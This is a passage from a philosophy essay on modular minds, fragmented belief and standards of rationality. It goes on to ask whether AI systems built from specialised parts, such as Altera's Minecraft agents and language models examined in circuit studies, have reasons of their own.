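The planner accepts beliefs on any subject, and the reason module can evaluate arguments on any subject. If both count as modules, the word "module" may now apply to any part of a mind, which would make massive modularity true but uninteresting. Wilson makes this complaint about Carruthers's later book, *The Architecture of the Mind*. Carruthers drops features from Fodor's list when some mental systems seem not to have them, and Wilson argues that this method could lead him to drop them all. Wilson writes that "any modularity thesis worth its salt" must amount to more than the claim that the mind has lots of components.

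Carruthers replies that his particular proposals matter more than what we call them. He still restricts what counts as a module, saying in *On Fodor's Problem* that modules are separable functional components whose processes are significantly encapsulated. Sperber requires a module to be distinguishable in the brain and to have its own developmental history, so a box in a psychologist's diagram need not be a module. The thesis isn't trivial, because it would be false if, say, all our thinking went on in one undivided process that could consult everything we believe. But it is much weaker than the claim that the entire mind is made up of Fodor's kind of module.

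In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) argue that the whole dispute comes from confusing levels of description. We can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the molecule responsible for the taste, but it is a mistake to look for the taste in a drawing of the molecule. At the *intentional* level, we describe a mind as belonging to someone who has beliefs and makes decisions. At the *functional* level, we describe only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at a third level, we describe how those mechanisms are physically built.

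In Pietraszewski and Wertz's view, Fodor was working at the intentional level. His modules are the parts of the mind beyond "your" control or knowledge, as when you keep seeing an illusion that you know to be false. His central systems are where "you" are. Evolutionary psychologists are describing mechanisms at the functional level, where no mechanism has access to everything, so calling only some of them encapsulated is meaningless. Pietraszewski and Wertz therefore call massive modularity "boringly axiomatic" at this level, and they think it sounds absurd only to people who believe it leaves "you" out of the mind.

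Egeland (2024) replies in *Making sense of the modularity debate* that many people on both sides instead use "modularity" to mean that mechanisms are domain-specific. That claim doesn't follow from the theory of natural selection, because selection could have produced some mechanisms that work on many kinds of information. Egeland's example is intelligence. Many researchers think that a general ability contributes to people's performance on a wide range of tests, while many evolutionary psychologists propose a collection of specialised abilities. Depending on their details, these views make different predictions about whether people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and distinguishing between levels can't settle which view is right.

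Egeland seems right that there is a real empirical dispute, but Pietraszewski and Wertz's distinction is still useful for thinking about agents. None of the forager's mechanisms is the forager, because the forager is the whole animal. The lack of such a part is therefore no evidence that the forager lacks reasons. It also doesn't show that every collection of mechanisms is an agent. Only some arrangements of mechanisms make it true that an agent is reasoning, and we still need to know what distinguishes them.

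### When the reasoning belongs to the agent

Sperber asks who or what does the thinking if every part of the mind has a limited job and limited information. He says an optimist would answer that the whole network does, because it has access to all the information in it. But a library contains all the information in its books and doesn't draw any conclusions from them. For the network to think, information in one part has to be able to change what happens in another.

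The visual system's calculation of depth is a kind of inference, but it isn't the person's reasoning, because the person's aims and most of their other knowledge can't affect it. Carruthers's simple planner is closer to the agent's own reasoning, because what it does depends on what the animal wants and how the animal believes it can get it. But only the strongest desire affects the planner, so it could lead the forager to the far bush despite what the predator module had registered about hawks.

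When the forager mentally rehearses a plan, its other aims and information can change the plan. The rest of the animal can therefore correct the result, roughly as remembering the street cleaning corrects the thought that it has rained. Some relevant facts may still have no effect, but people also overlook facts. When they do, they reason badly, but we still say that the reasoning is theirs.

A stricter view would require the agent to see the premises as supporting the conclusion, but it can't require this at every step, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows. It then demands another premise linking that one to the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without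 first considering whether to do so. Sperber compares a module that does this to a reflex, and people need such reflexes as much as the forager does.

An agent that can evaluate its reasons can also reason in other ways, such as giving up a plan because a friend has found a flaw in it. The forager can't do that. But if it avoids the far bush because imagining the trip brought the hawk to mind, and it would have gone if it had been starving, then its own aims and information determine what it does. That seems enough for the reasoning to be the forager's, even though it could never explain its reasoning to anyone.

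## Are human minds integrated enough to meet the standard?

People also fail to put together things they know. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend went upstairs to turn on the computer and check email instead. They knew that computers need electricity, and were embarrassed when nothing happened. The forager makes a similar mistake when it walks towards a flock of finches even though one of its modules holds the information that hawks follow finches.

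Cases like this suggest a reply to anyone who thinks that a modular agent is too divided to have reasons:

1. People often act for reasons of their own.
2. People often fail to combine what they know, even when it matters.
3. Therefore an agent can have reasons of its own without combining everything it knows.
4. Therefore a modular agent's failure to combine everything it knows does not show that it has no reasons.

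Egan's friend went upstairs for a reason, to read email, even though the plan was hopeless. So the reply shows that reasons don't require full integration, but they might still require more than the forager has. Whether the comparison helps the forager depends on how people's minds are divided and what people can do about it.

### A street, a railway and a divided mind

David Lewis gives the best-known example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs can't all be true, because the first two put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart.

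In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if Lewis's beliefs had formed a single system, he would have been committed to believing that the moon is made of cheese. He says that they instead formed overlapping fragments, none of which contained all three beliefs. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, another included his belief about the railway's, and both included the belief that the street and railway were parallel. He relied on different fragments in different situations. When he eventually brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

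Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the track if he is on the train. To get from the street to the track, or back, he walks at right angles to whichever one he is on. Philosophers often compare beliefs to a map that we steer by, but no single map of Princeton would make sense of everything this man does.

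A mind can be fragmented without being inconsistent. Egan's character Lucille can't name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it is Gretl, she says yes at once. The same information would answer both questions, but she can use it for only one.

A fragment in this sense is a body of information, while a module is a system that processes information. Lewis could presumably apply the same powers of reasoning to either fragment, but the forager's food and predator modules differ in how they work as well as in what information they hold. Lewis's case therefore supports the reply's second premise but doesn't show that people consist of modules.

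### How rational does a believer have to be?

Davidson and Dennett thought that a creature's states must fit together to some extent before we can call them beliefs and desires. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how well they must fit and looks for an answer between two extremes. At one extreme, people believe whatever they would say yes to, even if they never act on it or draw any conclusions from it, so knowing their beliefs would tell us almost nothing about what they will do. At the other, a believer does everything that would be appropriate given their beliefs and desires, and makes every inference needed to work out what that is.

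No human could meet the second standard. For centuries mathematicians wanted to know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. They could not work out whether this followed from axioms they accepted, but nobody concluded that they did not really accept the axioms.

People can't keep their beliefs perfectly consistent either. One way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to check every combination of truth and falsity for the simple statements that make them up. With 100 independent statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion combinations a second, the test would take about 40 trillion years. Quicker methods exist for many cases, but people have far more than 100 beliefs. Cherniak points out that trying to be perfectly consistent would be irrational for a creature with limited time.

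His alternative is *minimal rationality*. An agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. It must also make some of the useful inferences and eliminate some of its inconsistencies. And it must avoid enough inappropriate actions, since otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually qualify. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the dam will break if it rains, can overlook many consequences of these beliefs and still hold them. But if they live below the dam and never draw *any* useful conclusion from them, we have no grounds for saying that they have the beliefs.

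The failures we should expect depend on how memory works. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a standard model in which people can think about only around six items at once and keep everything else in a long-term store, organised rather like a filing system. A man who looks into a petrol tank by the light of a match knows that flames ignite petrol, but he has filed the match under ways of seeing in the dark and the danger under ways of starting a fire. Cherniak similarly explains why microbiologists took so long to discover penicillin. At least ten years before the discovery, many of them knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they thought of the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as a piece of theory.

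The forager might well count as minimally rational, because minimal rationality requires only some useful inferences. A creature could make some about food and some about shelter without ever making one that involved both. This doesn't prove that the forager has beliefs, since Cherniak offers necessary conditions and leaves open whether they are sufficient. But a critic who wants to exclude the forager will need a standard that is stricter than minimal rationality and that people can still meet.

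### When a divided mind works better

Egan has argued since 2008 that fragmentation can be an advantage to a thinker who forms some beliefs unreliably and can't stop doing so. If these beliefs stay in one part of the mind, they do less damage to the thinker's other beliefs and actions.

Suppose the forager's predator module responds to 20 shadows a day, and 19 of them come from leaves. Running from a leaf takes only a few seconds. But if the animal also treated every alarm as evidence about how many hawks live nearby, it would abandon its best feeding place. It does better if the alarms make it run and have little effect on its other decisions.

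Egan also mentions a student who became convinced in a philosophy class that nothing causes anything. She can't play billiards with this in mind, so it may be reasonable for her to use one set of beliefs when arguing in the seminar and another when playing. A third advantage of dividing beliefs this way is economy, because a person can use only the beliefs a task requires. Someone driving round Baltimore needs their beliefs about Baltimore and not those about New Brunswick, though they would drive very badly if only the New Brunswick beliefs were available.

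Egan claims only that a divided mind is sometimes better, and the first advantage exists only if the mind has a flaw to contain. The same barriers also stop accurate information from spreading. If hawks really have moved into the field, the forager needs its alarms to affect where it feeds. Good design also doesn't make something an agent. Watertight compartments improve a ship, but they don't give it reasons to stay afloat. But Egan's argument does remove one reason to be suspicious of divided minds, the assumption that internal barriers must make a mind worse at thinking.

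### Are the fragments real?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby accepts that people often fail to use what they believe but denies that fragments explain it. Whether we remember something depends heavily on cues. For example, you might be unable to name the capital of Oregon until you see the letters "Sal". Two memories in the same memory system can have different cues, so the boundaries between fragments need not match any division that psychologists have found.

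Norby also thinks that the explanation is empty. On this explanation, Lewis acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" just means "guiding him", then he acts on the belief when he acts on it. The weaker claim that believers act on each belief in *some* circumstances doesn't distinguish beliefs from things we don't believe, because we sometimes act on those too. If a stranger complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, even though you know that the tooth isn't gold.

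Cherniak's idea that memory is organised into files partly answers the charge that appeals to mental fragments are empty, since a theory of how someone organises their memories can predict which connections they will miss. Norby would reply that the facts about memory then fully explain the missed connections, and that describing the mind as fragmented adds nothing.

The reply about human minds survives this criticism, because it requires only that people fail to combine what they know, and Norby agrees that they do. His account does, however, make people look less like the forager. If Lewis's lapse happened because he lacked the right cue, nothing inside him kept his three beliefs apart, and the right question could have brought them together at any time. But there may be no question, sight or smell that would bring together the information in the forager's modules.

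### Is a module's mistake the agent's irrationality?

Some divisions in the human mind are harder for information to cross than Lewis's. Suppose you know a friend is frowning because she has a headache. When you glance at her, you still automatically believe she is angry, because the system that detects emotions in faces cannot use what you know about the headache. In *Encapsulated Failures*, Jenkin (2025) asks whether such beliefs are irrational and considers three answers.

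The first, which Jenkin calls *Lenience*, is that beliefs need not respond to reasons when encapsulation prevents it. There are three grounds for it. People do not choose or control the structure of their minds, so perhaps they are not responsible for its effects. We can't be required to do what we are unable to do. And on a view that Jenkin associates with Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle, attitudes that do not respond to our reasons are not truly ours.

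The first two grounds excuse a modular agent for a belief it does have, as we might excuse someone for forgetting a name. Only the third implies that the belief isn't the agent's. So someone could accept Lenience because people can't help their architecture, and still hold that the mistaken belief about your friend is yours and not just a module's.

Jenkin rejects Lenience because some of these failures seem plainly irrational. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, for example, conflicted with each other, but he was also ignoring his memories of walks and landmarks. To separate the two faults, Jenkin asks us to imagine that Lewis had changed his beliefs on a whim and happened to get them right. His beliefs would then have been consistent, but he would still have ignored those memories. Feelings can be irrational in a similar way, as when people still feel like impostors at work after years of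 promotions and praise.

Her third example comes from chess. After years of practice, experts see which moves are available, because their knowledge of the rules has gradually shaped their vision. Jenkin imagines an amateur who knows the rules and has practised long enough for his vision to change in this way, but it hasn't. He looks at a board where he could castle, doesn't see the move, and automatically believes that it isn't there. Jenkin finds this belief irrational. She agrees that he lacks a skill, like a pianist who never masters a difficult passage, but thinks his belief is still at fault because his visual system was well equipped to acquire that skill.

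The second answer, *Austerity*, is that a failure due to encapsulation is as irrational as one due to laziness, because our architecture is part of who we are. Jenkin thinks this is too harsh. When a pencil standing in water looks bent, you may automatically believe for a moment that it is bent, although you know better, but this hardly makes you irrational. She also compares two employees who have equally good evidence that they are doing well. One believes the evidence but feels inadequate, while the other feels confident but believes they are about to be fired. The second employee seems more irrational, which Jenkin attributes to emotions being more encapsulated than ordinary beliefs.

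Jenkin's own view, *Architectural Sensitivity*, is that these failures are irrational, but less so the more encapsulated the system that produced them. She calls the relation inversely proportional, but she also says the irrationality is zero for a perfectly encapsulated system, and strict inverse proportion would never reach zero. A simpler formula, on which the irrationality is 1 − *e* and *e* is the degree of encapsulation from 0 to 1, fits her cases better. Lewis's fragments would have a low *e*, emotions a middling one, and vision at a given moment a high one. Jenkin bases this ordering on our intuitions about the cases, which she acknowledges could be misleading.

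Even if Jenkin is right, an agent is not necessarily irrational whenever one of its modules goes wrong. As she states it, the requirement to respond to reasons covers only reasons the agent already has. If a falling leaf sets off the predator module and nothing in the forager indicates that it is a leaf, the module has made an error but the forager has not broken this requirement. For the same reason, a beginner who doesn't know about castling isn't irrational for missing the move. Jenkin also judges single attitudes rather than whole agents, and she thinks an agent's rationality may depend partly on how well it monitors and trains the systems that produce its attitudes.

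Her account also assumes that there is an agent to whom the beliefs and reasons belong. She says that an agent has a reason if it can use that reason to guide its inferences or actions in some part of its mind. This is easy to apply to people, but with the forager we would first have to know whether the *animal* uses the information in its food module or only the module does. So we can use Jenkin's view to decide how severely to judge a person for an encapsulated belief, but not to establish that the forager has reasons.

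### Noticing a conflict and repairing it

A critic of modular agents can use Lewis's story against the reply, because Lewis changed his mind once he considered his three beliefs together and saw that they conflicted. Egan's friend likewise understood at once why the computer would not start, and people who fail Wason's card task can usually follow an explanation of the answer. On this view, people can have reasons without having combined everything they know, as long as they can bring together the pieces that matter and repair a conflict when they notice one. The forager, unlike people, can't do this however long it has to think.

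This answer gives the critic a standard that people can meet, and it explains why we regard their lapses as *mistakes* and not just as limits on what they can do. Cherniak's minimal rationality similarly requires an agent to eliminate some inconsistencies when they arise. Many philosophers go further and treat a kind of repair as part of what belief is. As Helton explains in *The Revisability View of Belief*, they hold that a belief must *in fact* respond to evidence in some way, which is different from saying that it ought to.

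People are not always good at repair, however. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after we have measured them, and feelings of inadequacy may take years to fade. Nor do people always repair conflicts among their opinions. In *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2026) asked people without special training about the view that we see objects directly and the view that we see them by being aware of images in our minds. In studies of 500 and 319 people, between 13% and 26% agreed with both views, depending on the sample and the method of classification.

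Most of these people also judged the two views to be incompatible, so they seem to have recognised the conflict and left it unresolved. They weren't answering at random, because their answers were fairly stable when they repeated the questionnaire about a month later, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.75. Fischer and colleagues suspect that some participants' views had become more consistent with each other by then, which would have lowered the correlations. But nobody had asked the participants to resolve the conflict, and nothing in their lives depended on it. The results show that noticing a conflict isn't enough to make people resolve it, but they don't show that these participants couldn't have done so.

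Another problem for the critic is that people seem to have reasons even when they cannot resolve the conflicts among their beliefs. Suppose a brain injury left Lewis permanently unable to think about the street and the railway together. He still walks along Nassau Street towards the east side of campus because he believes his department is there. It would be strange to say that he no longer walks that way for a reason, when nothing about the walk or the thoughts behind it has changed.

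A case in Forcehimes's *A theory of assessability for reasonableness* (2025) supports this. You think about car crashes, conclude that a seat belt would help, and put yours on. Unknown to you, the car contains a device that would have made you reach this conclusion if you had not been about to reach it yourself. You could not have decided otherwise, but the device never did anything, so your decision is as reasonable as it would have been without it. Forcehimes infers that whether we can assess an action as reasonable or unreasonable depends only on what actually caused it. If so, a person's unused ability to repair a conflict can't be what makes their action open to assessment.

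The critic could retreat to a claim about agents instead of single actions. If Lewis's injury had divided *all* his beliefs and aims into two sets that could never affect each other, we might wonder whether he was one agent or two. Egan raises the same question by imagining one agent who controls a body by day and another who controls it by night, and he says it isn't easy to tell how fragmented a single agent can be. The ability to repair conflicts may therefore matter more to whether someone's many reasons belong to one agent than to whether they have a reason on a particular occasion.

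### Owning a reason by reflecting on it

Other philosophers think the important difference between people and the forager is that people can reflect on their attitudes. Moran observes that I normally find out whether I believe it will rain by thinking about the weather, not by studying myself. He contrasts this with a patient whose analyst convinces her, with evidence, that she believes someone has betrayed her. But when she considers whether that person did betray her, she finds no reason to think so. She can report the belief as a fact about herself, but she can't express it as her own view of what happened. This is the idea behind the third ground for Lenience.

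Tyler Burge is interested in *critical reasoning*, in which a thinker evaluates their own attitudes and recognises reasons as reasons. Discovering that my own belief is unfounded immediately requires me to change it, whereas discovering that yours is unfounded doesn't immediately require me to change any belief of mine. Burge argues that critical reasoning would be impossible if we knew our own attitudes only the way we know other people's. Similarly, a module that registered errors in another module but had no effect on it might be more like a person noticing someone else's mistake than like an animal correcting itself.

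Christine Korsgaard comes closest to the argument from conflict. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she holds that a movement counts as an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole and not from some force inside the agent. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. By deciding on a principle, they make themselves into a whole that can act. Other animals don't have to do this, because their instincts settle how they respond to what they perceive. On Korsgaard's view, the forager could therefore act as a whole, but it could not have reasons in her full sense, which requires being aware of the grounds of one's action *as* grounds.

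Forcehimes draws the line in much the same place. He thinks only the products of critical reasoning can be reasonable or unreasonable, and he calls the actions of unsophisticated animals "areasonable". But he assumes this about animals to rule out rival theories, so using his theory as evidence against the forager would be circular. He also holds that an attitude or action is either fully open to this kind of assessment or not open to it at all, although an attitude that is open to it can change gradually from unreasonable to reasonable.

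Critics often argue that reflective accounts overintellectualise agency by requiring every agent to reflect on their reasons, which thoughtful adults do only occasionally. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has been brought up to believe that he ought to turn Jim in. When he reflects, he concludes that he is doing wrong. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck nevertheless acts for a good reason, because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. If agents owned only the reasons they endorse, this reason would not be Huck's own, because he does not endorse it.

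Hilary Kornblith adds that reflection is just another mental process, and one that often misleads us. If an impulse is not mine until I have reflected on it, it is unclear why the reflection is mine, and requiring further reflection would start a regress. Defenders can answer that we need only be *able* to reflect. That is more plausible, since nobody reflects before jumping away from a falling branch. But then the ability does nothing to produce the jump, and the person's reason for jumping may be no different from a deer's.

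Burge allows that animals and young children reason without evaluating their reasoning, and he has criticised other philosophers for overintellectualising perception and belief, so we should not read him, at least, as making the excessive demand. The ability to reflect may explain why we can ask people to justify themselves and why we blame them when they don't reconsider, but it doesn't follow that creatures without this ability have no reasons.

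### Three standards of integration

The dispute about people involves three standards, and it is easy to slide from one to another. *Actual consistency* requires that an agent's attitudes do not conflict. A *tendency to repair* requires that when they do conflict, something in the agent normally brings them back into line. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the agent can consider its reasons and accept them as good ones. The results differ a good deal between agents:

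| Agent | Actual consistency | Tendency to repair | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with one setting | Passes trivially | Fails | Fails |
| Adult human being | Fails | Passes, unevenly | Passes for many reasons, not all |
| Rat | Fails | Passes in some cases | Fails |
| Forager with unconnected modules | Fails when its goals clash | Fails | Fails |

Actual consistency is a poor test of whether something has reasons. Every human adult fails it, while a thermostat passes because it has only one target and so no conflicting ones. The reply that human minds fall short too is therefore decisive against anyone who relies on this standard. It has less force against reflective endorsement, which most adults manage at least sometimes, but that standard excludes infants and implies that Huck's good deed was not truly his own.

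A tendency to repair is the most plausible of the three as a test of whether an agent's reasons form a single point of view. It is also close to Shea's requirement that agents keep their goals from undoing one another. The forager with unconnected modules does worse than people by this standard, even though people are inconsistent too, because it has no way to correct its conflicts. If its shelter module throws out the seeds that its food module brought in, nothing in the animal will ever resolve the conflict.

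But its problem is that its modules are unconnected, not that it has modules. Repair also doesn't have to begin with noticing a contradiction. The rats that avoided sugar but still pressed a lever for it only had to taste it again for the two behaviours to become consistent. People often need the same kind of help. Someone with Lewis's three beliefs might never see that they conflict until a wrong turn brings him out at the railway when he was expecting the street. A critic might say that the rats' change isn't repair, because they learned something new instead of combining what they already knew, but that objection would apply to these human cases too.

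## Do AI systems made of specialised parts have reasons of their own?

Engineers decide how to connect the parts of a machine, so artificial systems ought to be easier to judge than animals, whose wiring we mostly have to infer. Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) describes some of the simplest examples, imaginary machines built from a few sensors, wires and motors. One has two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, which looks like an attack. If each sensor instead drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away and seems afraid.

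Rodney Brooks's robots, built from layers of simple routines, could do much more than steer towards a lamp, but they also had no internal model of the world. We can explain exactly why the vehicle heads for the lamp without mentioning aims. This encourages the sceptical thought that a full account of the wiring might make talk of aims unnecessary for animals and people as well.

### An agent that catches circles

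De Pinedo and Noble reply that even very simple agents need a description at the agent level. Their main example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. It moves left and right along a track while circles and diamonds fall towards it. Seven distance sensors point upwards, five neurons process their signals, and two more neurons control its movement. Beer evolved the agent to catch circles and avoid diamonds rather than programming it to do so. The agents that did this best passed on their network settings, and after many generations the best one succeeded more than 97% of the time.

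Beer then analysed this agent mathematically and found he could explain its behaviour without any internal detectors for circles or diamonds. He concluded that explanations of cognition may not need representations. De Pinedo and Noble accept the analysis but think Beer is wrong to give up agent-level descriptions as well. His equations describe how the network and its surroundings change from moment to moment, but someone who had only the equations would struggle to see that this activity served to catch circles. Beer himself had to describe the agent as a circle catcher to identify the behaviour he was using the equations to explain, so the mechanistic explanation depends on the agent-level one and cannot replace it.

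One could say much the same about a can-opener, whose gears make little sense until we know that it opens cans. De Pinedo and Noble treat something as an agent if an adaptive evolutionary process produced it, and they leave open whether anything else could qualify. But evolution also produced livers, which are not agents, so their account must also rely on a further condition, perhaps that the thing copes with its surroundings as a whole.

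Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the circle catcher has reasons, and de Pinedo and Noble deliberately avoid relying on rationality. They say that Mary went to the shop because she needed milk, but that the circle catcher moved left because selection had made it catch circles and one was falling on its left. The second explanation describes the whole agent without implying that, from its point of view, anything counted in favour of moving. The circle catcher also seems to fail Hurley's holism condition, because its aim never varies. It has no state like hunger that could make a circle worth catching only at some times. It fails because it can do so little, not because it has modules, since it is a single small network.

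### Agents that said one thing and did another

Designers of more recent agents have faced the problem described by the argument from conflict in practice. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes agents that played the video game Minecraft in groups of ten to more than a thousand. Each agent ran ten modules at the same time, for tasks such as remembering, setting goals, talking and acting. Several modules used a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

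Suppose an agent called Abby has one module for talking and another for acting, and Bob asks her for a pickaxe. The talking module produces "Sure thing!" while the acting module sends Abby off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have, and the mistake spreads through the group. Producing the words and the action together would prevent this mismatch, but Altera thought that method would not work for agents that also had to control their gaze, facial expressions and separate parts of the body.

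Altera instead added a controller that makes all the high-level decisions. The modules write to a shared store of information, and a bottleneck passes only a selection of it to the controller. The controller then broadcasts its decision to the other modules, so what Abby says depends on what she is going to do.

Broadcasting alone only keeps the modules in sync. Abby's words would match her actions even if the controller made its decisions at random. She might give Bob the pickaxe, ask for it back and give it to him again, announcing each step accurately. To have unity of purpose, she would also need to make decisions that don't undo one another.

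Whether the controller can provide this depends on what information goes into its decisions. In one experiment, a chef had a limited supply of food and met four hungry characters, who showed it varying degrees of affection and hostility. Over six runs, the chef tended to feed the characters who, in its judgement, valued it most. Information about feelings therefore affected what the agent did with food, even though a separate module dealt with social matters. The forager lacks this kind of connection, but the experiment does not show how much the controller contributed to it. When Altera tested individual agents with a module removed, it removed the one that compares an action's expected and actual results, not the controller.

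The bottleneck also gives the designers a lot of control. They can make an agent sociable, for example, by ensuring that social information always gets through. The agent can still act on that information, just as the forager could act on weights that an experimenter had set once and left alone. But if nothing in the agent's situation could ever make social information matter less, the filter would reflect the designers' priorities more than the agent's.

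A promise that affected what Abby did later would be a better sign of unity. Suppose she tells Bob she will bring him the pickaxe and then notices some diamonds. The promise would be such a sign if it counted against going after them. Her words could match her actions at every moment even if she forgot the promise as soon as she had made it.

### Can an artificial system act for a reason?

A robot's programming and surroundings explain what it does. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) asks whether robots can also act for motivating reasons, which are considerations that they take to favour what they do.

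Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two approaches to deciding whether a system is an agent. The behavioural approach is to check whether the system acts like an agent, or whether we need to attribute beliefs and desires to it to make sense of what it does. The architectural approach is to start from clear cases of agents and identify what inside them makes them agents.

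Wong thinks we need to consider both behaviour and architecture. People readily see agency in films of moving geometric shapes, so behaviour alone can mislead us, as Braitenberg's vehicles also show. Relying only on architecture could make us wrongly dismiss a system because it is not built like us. Wong discusses Tyler Burge's architectural condition that an action must come from an individual's central capacities and not purely from its subsystems. Before Altera added the controller, Abby's "Sure thing!" would have failed this condition. Burge thinks that even some single-celled organisms meet it, so the central capacities need not include a separate reasoner.

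Wong applies both approaches to ChatGPT. In one 2024 test, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. But the models of that period did badly on some puzzles that require abstraction, and Wong took this as a sign that their fluent conversation might not rest on the abilities that support it in people. We can infer little from those scores about the models of late 2026. Wong's point about method does not depend on the scores, and neither does the observation that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to produce outputs that earn more reward, may give a system goals of its own in some sense.

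Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, is more sceptical. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a program for explaining the model reports that the applicant's income made the most difference. Graff argues that the income was not the model's reason. Some philosophers think that reasons work through an agent's causal states or dispositions, but it is unclear how the model's states could amount to taking income to *count against* the loan. Others think that a reason must show what was good about a decision from the decision-maker's perspective, and the model has no concerns or beliefs that we could recognise. This argument is persuasive for a program that only classifies applications, but less so for a system that tries different means to a goal and gives up the goal when circumstances change.

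In the doctoral thesis *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff also argues that AI systems have no moral reasons, because they do not share our "form of life", an idea from Wittgenstein. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, Graff's view is that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible. Graff allows that, in a limited domain, an AI system might still respond well to morally important features of situations and settle moral conflicts well. The thesis develops a formal model that gives considerations numerical weights, combines them and could learn the weights from human input.

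This argument does not depend on whether a system has separate parts. It also does not obviously extend beyond morality, since an animal can have a reason to run from a hawk whether or not it belongs to a moral community.

Other philosophers start from Robert Brandom's account of rationality as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Roughly, someone who makes a claim commits to what follows from it, and others may ask them to justify it. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) argues that an AI system could count as a rational agent if it could play this game, however complex its network was. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Brandom. It argues that making a claim is an action the speaker must answer for, so if we cannot hold machines responsible for what they do, they cannot properly give reasons.

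The two sides disagree about responsibility, but both require more than plausible justifications. Self-regulation might be one thing AI systems lack. When people give reasons for what they do, they often then regulate their behaviour to fit what they said. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) argues that AI explanation systems do not do this. If a system's stated reasons never affected what it did later, they would be no better than Abby's "Sure thing!"

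### Why language models are not collections of narrow modules

Brooks built his robots' routines for particular jobs, but nobody designs a language model that way. Chai and Railton (2025) explain in *Agency in Humans and AI* that such models come from fairly generic learning algorithms and large amounts of data, without rules written in advance. The same network can discuss birds, rents and grammar. Even the modules in Altera's Project Sid agents were unlike the forager's, because the talking module could talk about almost anything. The argument from conflict therefore applies to these agents much better than the argument from generality does.

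A language model's design does not encapsulate its parts either. The model's main components are *attention heads*, which move information between places in a text, and *MLP blocks*, which process the information at each place. Each component reads from a shared channel and adds its output to that channel, so it can influence any later component. Training could still produce specialised mechanisms within this design, perhaps even a large collection of narrow tricks.

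Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for specialised mechanisms in five fairly small models, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they identified the 10% of the model's parts that contributed most to the answer. The parts that appeared in at least half of these sets formed the *circuit* for the task. They then disabled the circuit and measured the model's accuracy on 200 new examples. They ran this procedure on whole components and again on individual MLP neurons, using two methods of scoring the parts.

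| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's most important parts that belonged to the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 1–5 percentage points | 27–29 percentage points |

The models used much the same components for every example of a task, but they also used them for other tasks. Addition was a partial exception, because disabling the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy at addition and 25% of their accuracy at the other tasks. At the level of neurons, the circuits were much more specific to a task but covered little of what happened in any one example.

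The shared components could support the view that language models rely on general mechanisms, and the neurons could support the view that the models rely on many narrow ones. But Li and Subramani warn that shared components need not mean a shared procedure. A power cut stops both a dishwasher and a radio, even though they work differently.

A single task may not have a single mechanism either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides four tasks into 32 variants and tests, for 136 pairs of variants across three models, whether the circuit for one variant can replace the circuit for the other. In pairs where neither circuit could replace the other, a median of 45% of their most important connections overlapped, only slightly less than the median of 54% in pairs where each could replace the other. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to what circuits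 can do, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures overlap and function separately.

These findings are about performance. Disabling a circuit shows what a model needs to get an answer right, but not whether the model has reasons for what it does. Similarly, damage to a woman's visual system might show what she needs to judge how far away a cup is, but not whether she has any reason to reach for it. A model could do arithmetic with a thousand separate tricks and still use the total sensibly, as people do with the multiplication tables they memorised at school.

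Evidence that an AI system has reasons would have to show that information from one task can change its choice in another, and that the effect depends on an aim. Suppose someone planning a party tells a model that one guest is allergic to nuts, and later asks it to order a cake. If the model avoids nuts, but would not have done so had the guest cancelled, then its choice depends on both the allergy and the purpose of the cake, regardless of whether one circuit or many produced the choice.

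### Do a model's choices fit together?

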